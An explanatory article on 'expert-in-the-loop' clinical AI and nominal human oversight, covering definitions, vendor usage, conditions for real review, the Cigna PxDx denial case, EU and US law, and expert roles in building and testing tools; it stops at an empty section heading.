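# Expert-in-the-loop clinical AI and human oversight in name only

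## What "expert-in-the-loop" means

Expert-in-the-loop is a way of designing healthcare AI in which people with relevant clinical expertise review a system's content or outputs and can change them. It is narrower than human-in-the-loop, which covers any design in which a person takes part in a system's operation, whatever their expertise. Health informatics researchers were already writing about experts and doctors in the loop in the 2010s. Since 2025, companies that sell medical AI, or that sell clinicians' time to its developers, have adopted the phrase and apply it to several quite different kinds of work.

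A hospital doctor asks an AI tool how much enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, to give a patient with severe kidney disease. Specialists may have written the reference article the tool draws on. Other specialists may have graded the tool's replies to test questions before the company released it. Or the hospital may have a pharmacist check this answer before anyone gives the drug. A seller could describe any of these arrangements as having experts in the loop, but only the pharmacist sees the answer for this patient and can stop the doctor from acting on it.

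### How an AI answer goes wrong

The tool in the example runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next and can write fluent replies to questions. On its own, an LLM answers from patterns it picked up in training, and its sentences are hard to trace back to a source. Many clinical tools therefore use grounding, in which software first searches a chosen body of text for relevant passages and the model then has to build its answer from them. Wolters Kluwer (2025), which publishes the medical reference work UpToDate, announced one such tool in September 2025. It is called UpToDate Expert AI and answers from UpToDate's own articles. An expert checking a grounded answer has to check both whether the source passage is right and whether the answer follows from it.

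An answer that does not follow from its sources may contain a hallucination, a statement that neither the sources nor the facts support. In the dosing case, the tool might give a figure that appears in none of the passages it retrieved. *Toward Clinical Generative AI* (Bragazzi and Garbarino, 2024) describes a small trial in which 11 medical students, trainee surgeons and senior surgeons wrote up standardized patient histories by typing, by dictation or with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT documents were the most comprehensive and the best organized, but slightly more than a third of them contained incorrect information. This combination makes such text awkward to check, because busy readers judge whether to trust a document partly by how well organized it is.

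An omission, where an output leaves out clinically important information it should contain, is harder to see. Suppose the tool correctly quotes the ordinary dose of enoxaparin but doesn't mention that patients with severe kidney disease need less. Every sentence in the answer matches a source, so a reviewer who compares the two line by line will find nothing wrong. To notice the gap, she has to know what should be there, and a person without relevant training usually doesn't.

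### In the loop, on the loop and in command

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by a group of independent experts that the European Commission appointed, distinguishes three modes of human oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and that they monitor it once it runs. Human-in-command means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

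All three could apply to the dosing tool at once. The pharmacist who approves each answer is in the loop. A safety team that helped design the tool and now watches its error reports is on the loop. A hospital drug committee that forbids using the tool for blood thinners is in command, though its members may never read an answer.

Other sources use the same words differently. The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional society for people who work with health data, distinguishes in-the-loop from on-the-loop in a one-page diagram, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*. In-the-loop means that a person reviews and approves before any action, while on-the-loop means that the AI acts by itself and a person supervises, stepping in if needed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes much the same distinction, based on how people take part in a system's operating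 cycle. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) uses a much broader definition, under which a system is human-in-the-loop if human input has an operational effect on its development, deployment, supervision or governance.

The disagreement affects who counts as in the loop. Suppose a physician writes test questions for the dosing tool before launch and never sees it again. Under the European definitions, she does the first half of on-the-loop work. AMIA would place her in a separate "design loop" in its diagram, and under its in-the-loop and on-the-loop categories she has no part in the tool's decisions. Lazaros and colleagues would count her as in the loop without qualification. They complain of a lack of standardized terminology, and when they selected studies for their review, they needed a rule to exclude papers that used the vocabulary of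 human-in-the-loop without specifying what the human did.

### What the word "expert" adds

The three European modes specify when a person can step in, but not what that person must know. The word "expert" adds a requirement of clinical competence in the matter being judged. A dermatologist is a medical expert, but a hospital pharmacist is probably the better reviewer for the enoxaparin question, and a job title alone would not show this.

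Definitions in the literature are often looser. Rahman, Nandi and Hebert (2020), in *Amplifying Domain Expertise in Clinical Data Pipelines*, describe domain experts as people who need no training in computing and who both inform the design of data-driven algorithms and use them. Their examples include hospital administrators, and they deliberately do not distinguish between interns, residents and senior physicians. This definition is reasonable for designing better data tools for people who are not programmers, but it would be far too weak as a standard for checking doses.

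Sometimes no single person is competent to review an AI system's output. Bragazzi and Garbarino give the example of an AI system's diagnosis from radiology images, where specialists in radiology, oncology and pathology might each need to examine the diagnosis. They also note that experts have biases, disagree with one another and may approve a wrong recommendation, and that having a panel review each answer takes more time and money than everyday practice can spare. A panel's approval may also discourage people from testing the system against objective measures. Expertise makes a reviewer more likely to recognize an error, but the reviewer can still be wrong about the patient.

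A competent reviewer also needs the power to act. A pharmacist who receives the dosing answer an hour after the injection, or who can comment on it but not hold it back, cannot influence the result despite having the right training. Oversight in name only is review that is recorded but has little chance of changing the result. AMIA's diagram includes a similar warning that a human "check" is not enough.

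### From the doctor in the loop to the product page

Early users of the phrase meant that experts help an algorithm learn, rather than check its output. In *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, Holzinger (2016) used both "doctor-into-the-loop" and "expert-in-the-loop" to argue for interactive machine learning, in which an algorithm improves how it learns through exchanges with other agents, which can be human. His radiology example was a search system for medical images. A physician marks which of the first results are relevant, and the system uses the marks to improve the search.

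Holzinger wanted doctors in the loop for two reasons. Medical data sets are often small, especially for rare diseases, so an algorithm may have too few examples to learn from on its own. Doctors can also often diagnose reliably without being able to state the rules they follow, so programmers cannot simply write those rules into software. He acknowledged that there was little quantitative evidence that interactive methods worked, and that experiments were hard to repeat because nobody can copy a human expert.

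Holzinger compared four ways of building a model, from fully automatic to interactive learning, and noted that an expert could check the results at the end of any of them, even the automatic one. He considered a method interactive only if an expert stepped in while the algorithm was still learning. The meaning has since shifted, and much present-day talk of humans in the loop is about the final check.

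Generative AI drew more attention to checking what AI systems produce. Bragazzi and Garbarino proposed a model of "clinician-, expert-, and patient-in-the-loop" AI, a label that lists the clinician and the expert separately and adds the patient. They also proposed 11 ways to verify a system's output, including test vignettes, comparison with past cases of known outcome, expert panels, monitoring in live use and a feedback loop that sends clinicians' reports to the developers. The proposal is conceptual, and they did not test whether a system built on it makes fewer errors. *Integrating AI with healthcare expertise* starts from a similar idea, that a model of oversight common in finance and autonomous systems needs adapting to medicine and dentistry.

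The commercial use is easiest to follow at Wolters Kluwer. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reported the launch of UpToDate Expert AI as competition in generative AI for healthcare was growing. Two months later, HIT Consultant (2025) published a statement in which a company executive said customers wanted content and functionality "vetted by experts in the loop". Wolters Kluwer gave its fullest explanation that December in *Clinical experts-in-the-loop are essential for AI trust* (2025), arguing that the humans in the loop of a clinical tool must have clinical expertise and naming three kinds of work they do. More than 7,500 clinicians and other experts review research and incorporate it into UpToDate's articles. Clinical experts examine the tool's responses in internal testing, looking for hallucinations and for questions the tool should have declined. Experts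 also assess user feedback.

By this description, no company expert reads an answer before the doctor who asked for it does. The experts do their work either before the answer is generated or after it is delivered. That may well be sensible, since a doctor at the bedside can't wait for a panel, but a reader who takes "expert-in-the-loop" in AMIA's sense of approval before action would expect an expert to approve each answer first. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* mentions the "expert-in-the-loop" approach in the same sentence as multiple LLMs and more than 30 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), so software does much of the work between source article and answer.

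Firms that recruit clinicians for AI developers use the phrase for different tasks. MDisrupt's *Health Expert in the Loop* offers clinicians to choose and label training data, judge a model's outputs and help with continuing quality checks. The firm also sells very similar work as *Clinicians in the Loop*, which suggests that it makes no technical distinction between an expert and a clinician.

No standards body appears to have defined expert-in-the-loop, and neither Wolters Kluwer nor MDisrupt cites a standard definition. IEEE, an engineering association, does write standards, but its *Human In The Loop* is only a topic page and describes the broader term. Sellers have therefore been free to define expert-in-the-loop themselves, and each benefits from its own definition. Wolters Kluwer counts the writing of source content, which gives it credit for a large clinician-written library that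 newer rivals lack. MDisrupt earns money when developers hire clinicians, and its definition covers every stage at which they might. Wolters Kluwer also cites its own survey, in which 91% of physicians said they would feel more comfortable with generative AI tools if doctors and medical experts had created the source content. A survey of this kind measures physicians' comfort and cannot show whether the tools' answers are more often right.

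### Where experts review, and which experts

Experts can review a system while people build it, while clinicians use it, or while its makers and hospitals maintain it. During building, experts write or choose the source text, label data and grade test answers. Rahman and colleagues found that experts are needed even earlier, when engineers gather and clean patient records, because an engineer may not recognize that a database field is clinically relevant. To grade test answers consistently, experts often use a rubric, a prewritten list of criteria that a good answer to a given question must meet. For the enoxaparin question, a rubric might require the lower dose, a reminder to measure kidney function and a warning about bleeding. An expert who corrects the source article at this stage can improve thousands of later answers without seeing any of them.

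During use, a reviewer receives one output and can change it. This is the only point at which anyone can compare the answer with the actual patient. During maintenance, which starts once the tool is in service, experts read complaints, sample past answers and revise the content as guidelines change. They can prevent an error from recurring, but only after the first patient has been treated.

Experts' time is scarce at all of these points, so developers use automated checks, meaning any software that tests AI outputs without a person. A simple check flags every dose above a fixed limit. A more ambitious one is an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the output of another model or its own. An LLM judge can apply the enoxaparin rubric to ten thousand answers overnight, but it may miss the same errors as the model it grades because both are the same kind of software.

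The place where review happens is easy to confuse with the reviewer's role. The expert behind the product works for its developer or publisher, while the clinician who uses it works for the patient. Wolters Kluwer distinguishes front-line clinicians from the further experts behind the technology, but the definition by Rahman and her co-authors combines both roles in one person. The distinction matters because the two people have different information. The expert may know that the tool handles kidney disease badly but has never met the patient. The clinician knows that the patient weighs 48 kilograms and bled last year, but not how the tool performed in testing.

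Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, define the term mainly through the second role, in which clinicians and other professionals validate, refine or override a system's recommendations at critical decision points. They conclude that such arrangements outperform both AI alone and clinicians alone. Their narrative review covers topics from mammography to drug discovery and does not pool results, so its conclusion gives a hospital little idea of how many wrong doses its own doctors would stop.

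That number depends heavily on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The catch rate, the share of the AI errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer detects and corrects, is the plainest measure of how well review resists this bias. If a doctor sees 50 wrong answers in a year and corrects 30, the catch rate is 60%, and 20 wrong answers reach patients. More careful review would catch some of those 20, though perhaps not all. A doctor who did not know that enoxaparin needs a lower dose in severe kidney disease would not notice that an answer had left this out, however carefully she read it. The double-fault rate is the share of cases in which clinician and model, each working alone, are both wrong.

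## What separates real review from a signature

A pharmacist's name beside every AI answer about enoxaparin in a hospital's log shows only that she clicked a button. Whether she could have stopped a wrong dose depends on what she knew, what she saw, how long she had and what happened when she objected.

A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, as summarized in Duke Health's *Comment*, names four conditions for real review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 reports, cautions that having a nurse at the end of a workflow does not prove that the review was informed, timely or independent. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says institutions should specify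 who reviews, when, with what information, with what room for independent judgment, and with what power to reverse a decision.

These lists and a few other sources together give seven conditions that a hospital can check against its own records, though no single source lists all seven. The reviewer needs competence in the matter, the evidence behind the output, enough time, her own independent judgment, and the authority to change or stop the output. Her corrections must reach the system, and someone must measure how many errors she catches.

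### How a missing condition shows up in the records

A competent reviewer understands both the clinical subject and the AI tool. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, argues that overseers must understand both the AI system and the prostate MRI workflow to decide when to override the software. If nobody arranges for this, each case goes to whoever is free. The same person approves answers about blood thinners, skin rashes and chemotherapy, and the hospital has no record that she was trained on the tool.

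Evidence means whatever the reviewer would need to reach the answer herself. For the dosing tool, that is the source passage plus the patient's weight and kidney results. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* calls this condition "reviewability". Hospitals whose record systems log every file that staff open can test it easily, because if a reviewer approves without looking at the evidence, the log has no matching visit to the patient's record. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight proposes a stricter test: whether an organization can recreate the exact data and rules in place when the reviewer approved. She says that most health insurers can show that somebody looked at a case, but far fewer can show what information the system had at the time. Her article comes from a vendor, CureIS Healthcare, and gives no figures for this claim.

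Lack of time is the easiest problem to detect. Clinicians who have too little of it approve cases in bursts, with nearly identical timestamps, and spend no longer on hard cases than on easy ones. *Beyond Automation* lists time first among the support healthcare organizations owe clinicians, and warns that without such support, a process with a human formally in the loop may remain "substantively machine-led."

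A reviewer judges independently if she forms a view of the case that doesn't start from the AI's answer. This is hard, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), because a clinician may examine an output less thoroughly if it fits what she already suspects, and a plausible suggestion may keep her from thinking of less common diagnoses. In a workflow without independence, the reviewer sees the AI's answer before she has entered anything, so there is no record of what she would have concluded alone. An agreement rate near 100% is an ambiguous warning sign, since reviewers should almost always agree with a tool that is almost always right.

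Some reviewers have the authority to override an AI tool but face extra work and legal risk when they use it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may go through unnecessary care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she risks liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool is right. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, 21 of 65 radiologists reported concern about their legal exposure when overriding it. The imbalance may also be built into the software, which may require a written reason for each override but none for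 an acceptance. Reviewers with no authority at all can write in a comment box but cannot hold the output back.

Correcting one output does not fix the system that produced it. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborn hospital discharge as its test case, found that staff who recognized, documented or escalated a concern did not necessarily gain control over the final decision or the recurring workflow. The problem is visible when a reviewer makes the same correction week after week and records her reasons in a free-text field, but nobody changes the rule, the source text or the model.

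Real review also requires a measured catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers correct, because a reviewer could have all the other conditions in place and still miss most errors. AHRQ notes that putting a human in the loop assumes that people review AI outputs effectively and consistently, which is not always true, and that clinicians may grow less vigilant with a tool that rarely fails. A hospital can measure the catch rate by putting outputs with known errors into a test queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. It can also have other experts judge a random sample without seeing the original verdicts. Without such measurements, the safety dashboard shows that staff reviewed 100% of outputs but not how many errors they missed.

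### The PxDx case

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum drew on company documents and interviews with former employees to report how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, rejected certain claims with a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. PxDx matched claims against a list, so it was far simpler than the dosing tool, but the doctors' role was much like that of anyone who approves a machine's output.

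A team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for each illness. Software compared claims with this list and marked a claim for denial if the procedure did not match the diagnosis. Marked claims went to a medical director, a doctor whom the insurer employs to review claims. According to former employees, the director signed the denials in batches without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

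The documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials take a total of 100 hours of physician time.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician, and the test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. Cigna's letter called the test "not medically necessary." When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which nobody could have documented without a test. Seven months after the blood test, a doctor with no tie to Cigna read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

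Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect." It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied payment rather than care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, which calls for some caution, but Muney gave his name and said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials.

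Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Doctors signed the PxDx denials, so a check of their licences alone would have found nothing wrong. But regulators told the reporters that they expected medical directors to examine patient records, consult the coverage policy and use their expertise. California's rules call for a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of each claim. Maryland's insurance regulator said that a director who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. A former Cigna official recalled that staff thought the scheme might fall into a legal gray zone, and that the legal department approved it.

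PxDx clearly met only part of one of the seven conditions, since the directors had medical training. The former employees said the directors had no patient file and no occasion to form a judgment. Cigna measured the directors' work with a monthly scorecard that showed how fast each one cleared PxDx cases. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the scorecard counted wrong denials.

Appeals could not have made up for this, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents. The committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal program mainly for older people, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. The 80% cannot serve as an error rate for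 PxDx, because those cases differ from PxDx claims and people tend to appeal the denials they think they can win. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued in California, alleging that the company broke the state's rule on thorough and objective review.

### Minutes per case

Nobody needs leaked documents to find out whether reviewers have enough time. An employer already knows how many cases its reviewers handle and how many hours they work:

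minutes per case = reviewer hours × 60 ÷ number of cases

Cigna's records attribute roughly 60,000 denials in one month to one medical director. A full-time month has about 160 working hours, which allows just under ten seconds per denial even if the doctor did nothing else.

The same calculation applies to a hospital. Suppose the dosing tool gives 240 answers a day, and two pharmacists each have three hours to check them. That gives them 360 minutes, or a minute and a half per answer. If a proper check takes four minutes, with the source passage and the patient's kidney results open, they can check only 90 answers, and their signatures on the other 150 mean little. The four-minute figure should come from timing pharmacists who know that someone will grade their work, because timing them as they rush through a queue would make any workload look feasible.

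At an assumed five minutes per claim, real review of 60,000 claims a month would take 5,000 hours, the work of about 31 full-time doctors. Muney objected to manual review for the same reason, saying that it would mean hiring many more medical directors.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. In a company presentation that year, it estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passed through a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, real review would have cost more than it saved, so Cigna would have had no financial reason to deny the claims.

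### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a political agreement in May 2026 settled a long-running doubt by confirming that these duties cover AI-enabled medical devices, which already have their own regulation.

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the maker and the user of a system. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, this includes enabling overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a safe halt. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,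 training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, takes this to mean that each high-risk system needs qualified staff with the technical means to switch it off.

Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do, so a maker can comply even if the hospital's reviewers approve everything. Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak protection because a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it. The article has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators did not extend this requirement for independent verification to diagnoses.

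Hospitals have time to prepare because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the law firm COBALT gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

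The duties on medical devices may also shrink before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Commission must adopt further rules specifying which requirements may be limited for AI in regulated products. A text from the Council of the EU allows this only where product law already gives equivalent protection. The prostate-scan case study found no specific human-oversight requirement in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so the Commission would have trouble citing equivalent protection to justify an exemption from Article 14.

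In the United States, whether some software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a health professional can review its recommendations. In 2016, Congress exempted certain decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on several conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment." The FDA reissued its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but guidance cannot remove the condition because it comes from the statute.

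A tool can pass this test by showing its sources and reasoning to a doctor who could check them. Nobody has to show that doctors do check them or have time to. The FDA does not review software as a device if it meets all the conditions, so the doctor's opportunity to check partly replaces FDA review.

Two state laws on insurance denials come closer to regulating the review itself, and a reviewer who signed fifty denials in ten seconds would have trouble showing compliance with either. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight, it requires a medical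 director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

| Condition | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | FDA decision-support test | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant competence | Yes | User must be a health professional | Yes, in the specific clinical issues | Must be a medical director |
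| Evidence behind the output | Partly: overseers can interpret it | Yes | Yes, the patient's history and circumstances | Implied by individual review |
| Enough time | No | No | No | No |
| Independent judgment | Awareness of automation bias only | Software must make it possible | Partly: the tool may not decide | Yes |
| Authority to change or stop | Yes | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| Corrections reach the system | Partly: users report problems to the maker | No | Partly: periodic review of the tool | No |
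| Measured catch rate | No | No | No | No |

None of the four sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. None requires a clinical reviewer to form her own view before she sees the software's recommendation. Arizona's rule on independent judgment comes closest, but a director could read the recommendation first and sincerely believe that she had judged for herself.

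Professional bodies can go further than legislators, though their proposals are not binding. The American Medical Association has proposed a framework for clinical AI. As Knight summarizes it, a system's authority should depend on evidence, defined conditions of use and clear accountability. A hospital that adopted this principle would have grounds to ask for its reviewers' catch rate before relying on them.

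### Responsibility without control

Critics of human oversight object that a law can make someone responsible for an AI system's errors without giving that person the means to prevent them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the result in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, over which she had little control, and this protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples included a plane crash and a nuclear accident.

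Toro-Tobon and colleagues apply the objection to medicine, arguing that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention, and this approach depends on them to reliably detect errors in complex software while caring for patients.

In *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. Clinicians have little chance to question an algorithm's output, and some harms fall on patients who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, in patterns that a reviewer checking one case at a time will not detect. Giving reviewers ample time would not solve this second problem, because a pharmacist who checks one dose correctly still can't see that the tool underdoses one group of patients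 across the hospital. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to shift legal liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools, and to give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their planned oversight works. For a hospital, this would come close to having to measure how often reviewers catch an AI tool's errors before launching it.

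In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) proposes eventually removing the individual clinician from most of this work. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, he wants hospitals for now to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test AI systems for use with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of the systems' work. Price argues that this would help places with few specialists, where a rule requiring a clinician to check everything is hardest to follow. His plan works only for systems that prove safe on their own, and a tool that fails such a test would still need a competent reviewer.

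The best reply to the critics is that a patient needs somebody who can answer for a decision. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, which also warns against nominal checkpoints, argues that patients should be able to identify who is answerable, ask for meaningful human reconsideration, learn the reasons and obtain a remedy. Van Terheyden's case supports this in part. A named doctor had signed his letter, and he suspected from reading it that she had taken little care. Through the appeals process, he reached an outside doctor who read his file. But having a named doctor sign the letter did not prevent the error, and the correction depended on his being a physician and unusually persistent.

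There is little evidence on whether named responsibility helps patients in general. El Arab and colleagues found no study that tested what accountability or redress followed an AI-related error in nursing. A hospital could still name a reviewer for each decision while it and the developer bear most of the liability for errors she had no real chance to catch.

### Whom the public blames

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to test whether a doctor's involvement changes how people react when AI is part of a medical accident. They asked participants how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to file a complaint or take legal action.

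The first experiment had 299 participants, nearly all in the United Kingdom, and compared an accident involving AI alone, a physician alone, or both. The hospital's average responsibility rating was 5.80 with AI alone, 5.10 with both and 4.67 with a physician alone. Complaints and legal action followed the same order, and all the differences were statistically significant. Involving a physician reduced the blame on the hospital, but it still fared worse than if it had used no AI.

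The second experiment had 602 participants and covered three kinds of joint work, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the physician has a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces an output, which the physician then reviews or builds on. In interactive collaboration, the physician makes an independent assessment and incorporates the AI's input. The table gives the average ratings.

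| Arrangement | Hospital responsible | Likely to complain | Likely to take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive work made a clear difference. It brought ratings of responsibility and complaints significantly below those for AI alone, to levels not significantly different from those for a physician alone. The drop in legal action was not statistically significant (p = .068, against the usual cut-off of .05). Sequential review, in which a physician checks a finished output, did not significantly reduce any of the three. The pharmacist who approves the dosing tool's answers is doing sequential review, and a hospital that relies on it should not expect the public to be much more forgiving than if the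 AI had worked alone.

The experiments measured opinions about described events, so they cannot show which arrangement prevents more accidents, and people who say they would sue may not do so. The paper suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, but a hospital could do that by changing its brochures without changing its workflow.

The results also bear on Elish's argument, but only indirectly, because participants rated the hospital and not the individual doctor. If a reviewing physician shielded the institution from blame, participants should have rated the hospital clearly better under sequential review than with AI alone. They did not, but a court or a hospital's own inquiry might still blame the person who signed.

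## Experts who write the content and set the tests

Before a hospital switches on an AI tool, experts can prevent some of the errors that a pharmacist would otherwise have to catch. They write the text the tool draws on, label its training examples, decide which questions it should decline, write rubrics to test it, and try to make it fail.

In *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues explain how Wolters Kluwer tests UpToDate Expert AI. The company published the paper in May 2026, so it is a seller's account of its own product, but it is detailed enough to follow most of these steps.

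### Writing and grading the source text

An UpToDate author reads the published studies on a question, judges how far to trust them and writes a recommendation. A mistake in her article can spread to every answer that draws on it, and a reviewer who only checks answers against the article will not notice the mistake.

Post, Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically meaningful evidence in the age of AI*, argue that AI helps gather and combine evidence but that experts must keep the result clinically relevant and safe. Gordon Guyatt, a founder of evidence-based medicine, is a co-author, though the article appeared on Wolters Kluwer's website and promotes its tool. Readers can at least find out whose judgment they are relying on, because each UpToDate entry names the experts who wrote it and lists their conflicts of interest, according to a Quinnipiac University library guide.

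OpenEvidence, a rival tool, bases its answers on the medical literature, so its software does more of the work of weighing studies when a doctor asks a question. In July 2026, the company promoted a new feature that grades the evidence behind every answer (OpenEvidence, 2026). The feature uses GRADE, a method many guideline writers use to rate how much confidence a body of research deserves. The company argued that an answer's trustworthiness depends on the strength of this evidence, and that when reviewers approve answers afterwards, physicians must take the result on faith.

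Strong evidence helps a patient only if the AI tool's answer represents it correctly. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in answering 150 test questions. They confirmed none as fabricated, which is an achievement for a language model. But they checked whether the references existed, not whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims. An answer could cite a genuine trial of enoxaparin in patients with healthy kidneys and still give the wrong dose for a patient with impaired kidneys.

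### Labelling training examples

A company that trains its own model instead of building on someone else's needs examples of good answers, and experts have time to write only a limited number.

*Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* describes a way around this in fertility treatment. Researchers showed a model a few sample cases to imitate, then had it write examples of step-by-step clinical reasoning. Experts who did not know which method had produced each example rated the output substantially better when the sample cases were both detailed and varied. A small amount of careful expert writing can therefore shape a much larger training set, though it presumably spreads the experts' blind spots too.

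Experts may also disagree with the scores that developers use to choose between training methods. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, the method with the best automatic scores was a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. Two specialists leaned towards a model trained to imitate example answers, rating it higher for reasoning and treatment feasibility. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07 and .06), and the specialists agreed with each other only marginally. Both models also hallucinated too often for clinical use, so the study gives reason for caution about automatic scores but does not support recommending either method.

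### Questions the tool should decline

Wolters Kluwer designed UpToDate Expert AI to avoid answering when it cannot find a relevant passage in UpToDate. A tester can check this by asking questions that UpToDate does not cover. Elsevier, another medical publisher, also built guardrails against out-of-scope questions into its tool, according to *ClinicalKey AI*, an entry in the product registry of CHAI, an industry coalition.

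A tool that declines to answer too rarely will guess, but if it declines too often, doctors may ask a general chatbot that has no such limits. Dardas and colleagues do not report how often UpToDate Expert AI made either mistake.

Experts can also rule out a whole subject. Yaw Fellin, UpToDate's general manager, said in This Week Health's *Clinical AI on Trial* (2026), a podcast episode sponsored by Wolters Kluwer, that the company had kept drug dosing out of Expert AI until that summer because a wrong dose can be catastrophic. So for most of its first year, the tool was not supposed to answer the enoxaparin question. This protected patients from its dosing errors without relying on anyone to catch them, but doctors had to look up doses elsewhere.

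Fellin said the company added dosing once it had a systematic way to measure the tool's performance and report potential harm. He gave no error rate for doses. The May evaluation came before the change, so its figures don't measure how well the tool handles doses.

### How a rubric turns judgment into a score

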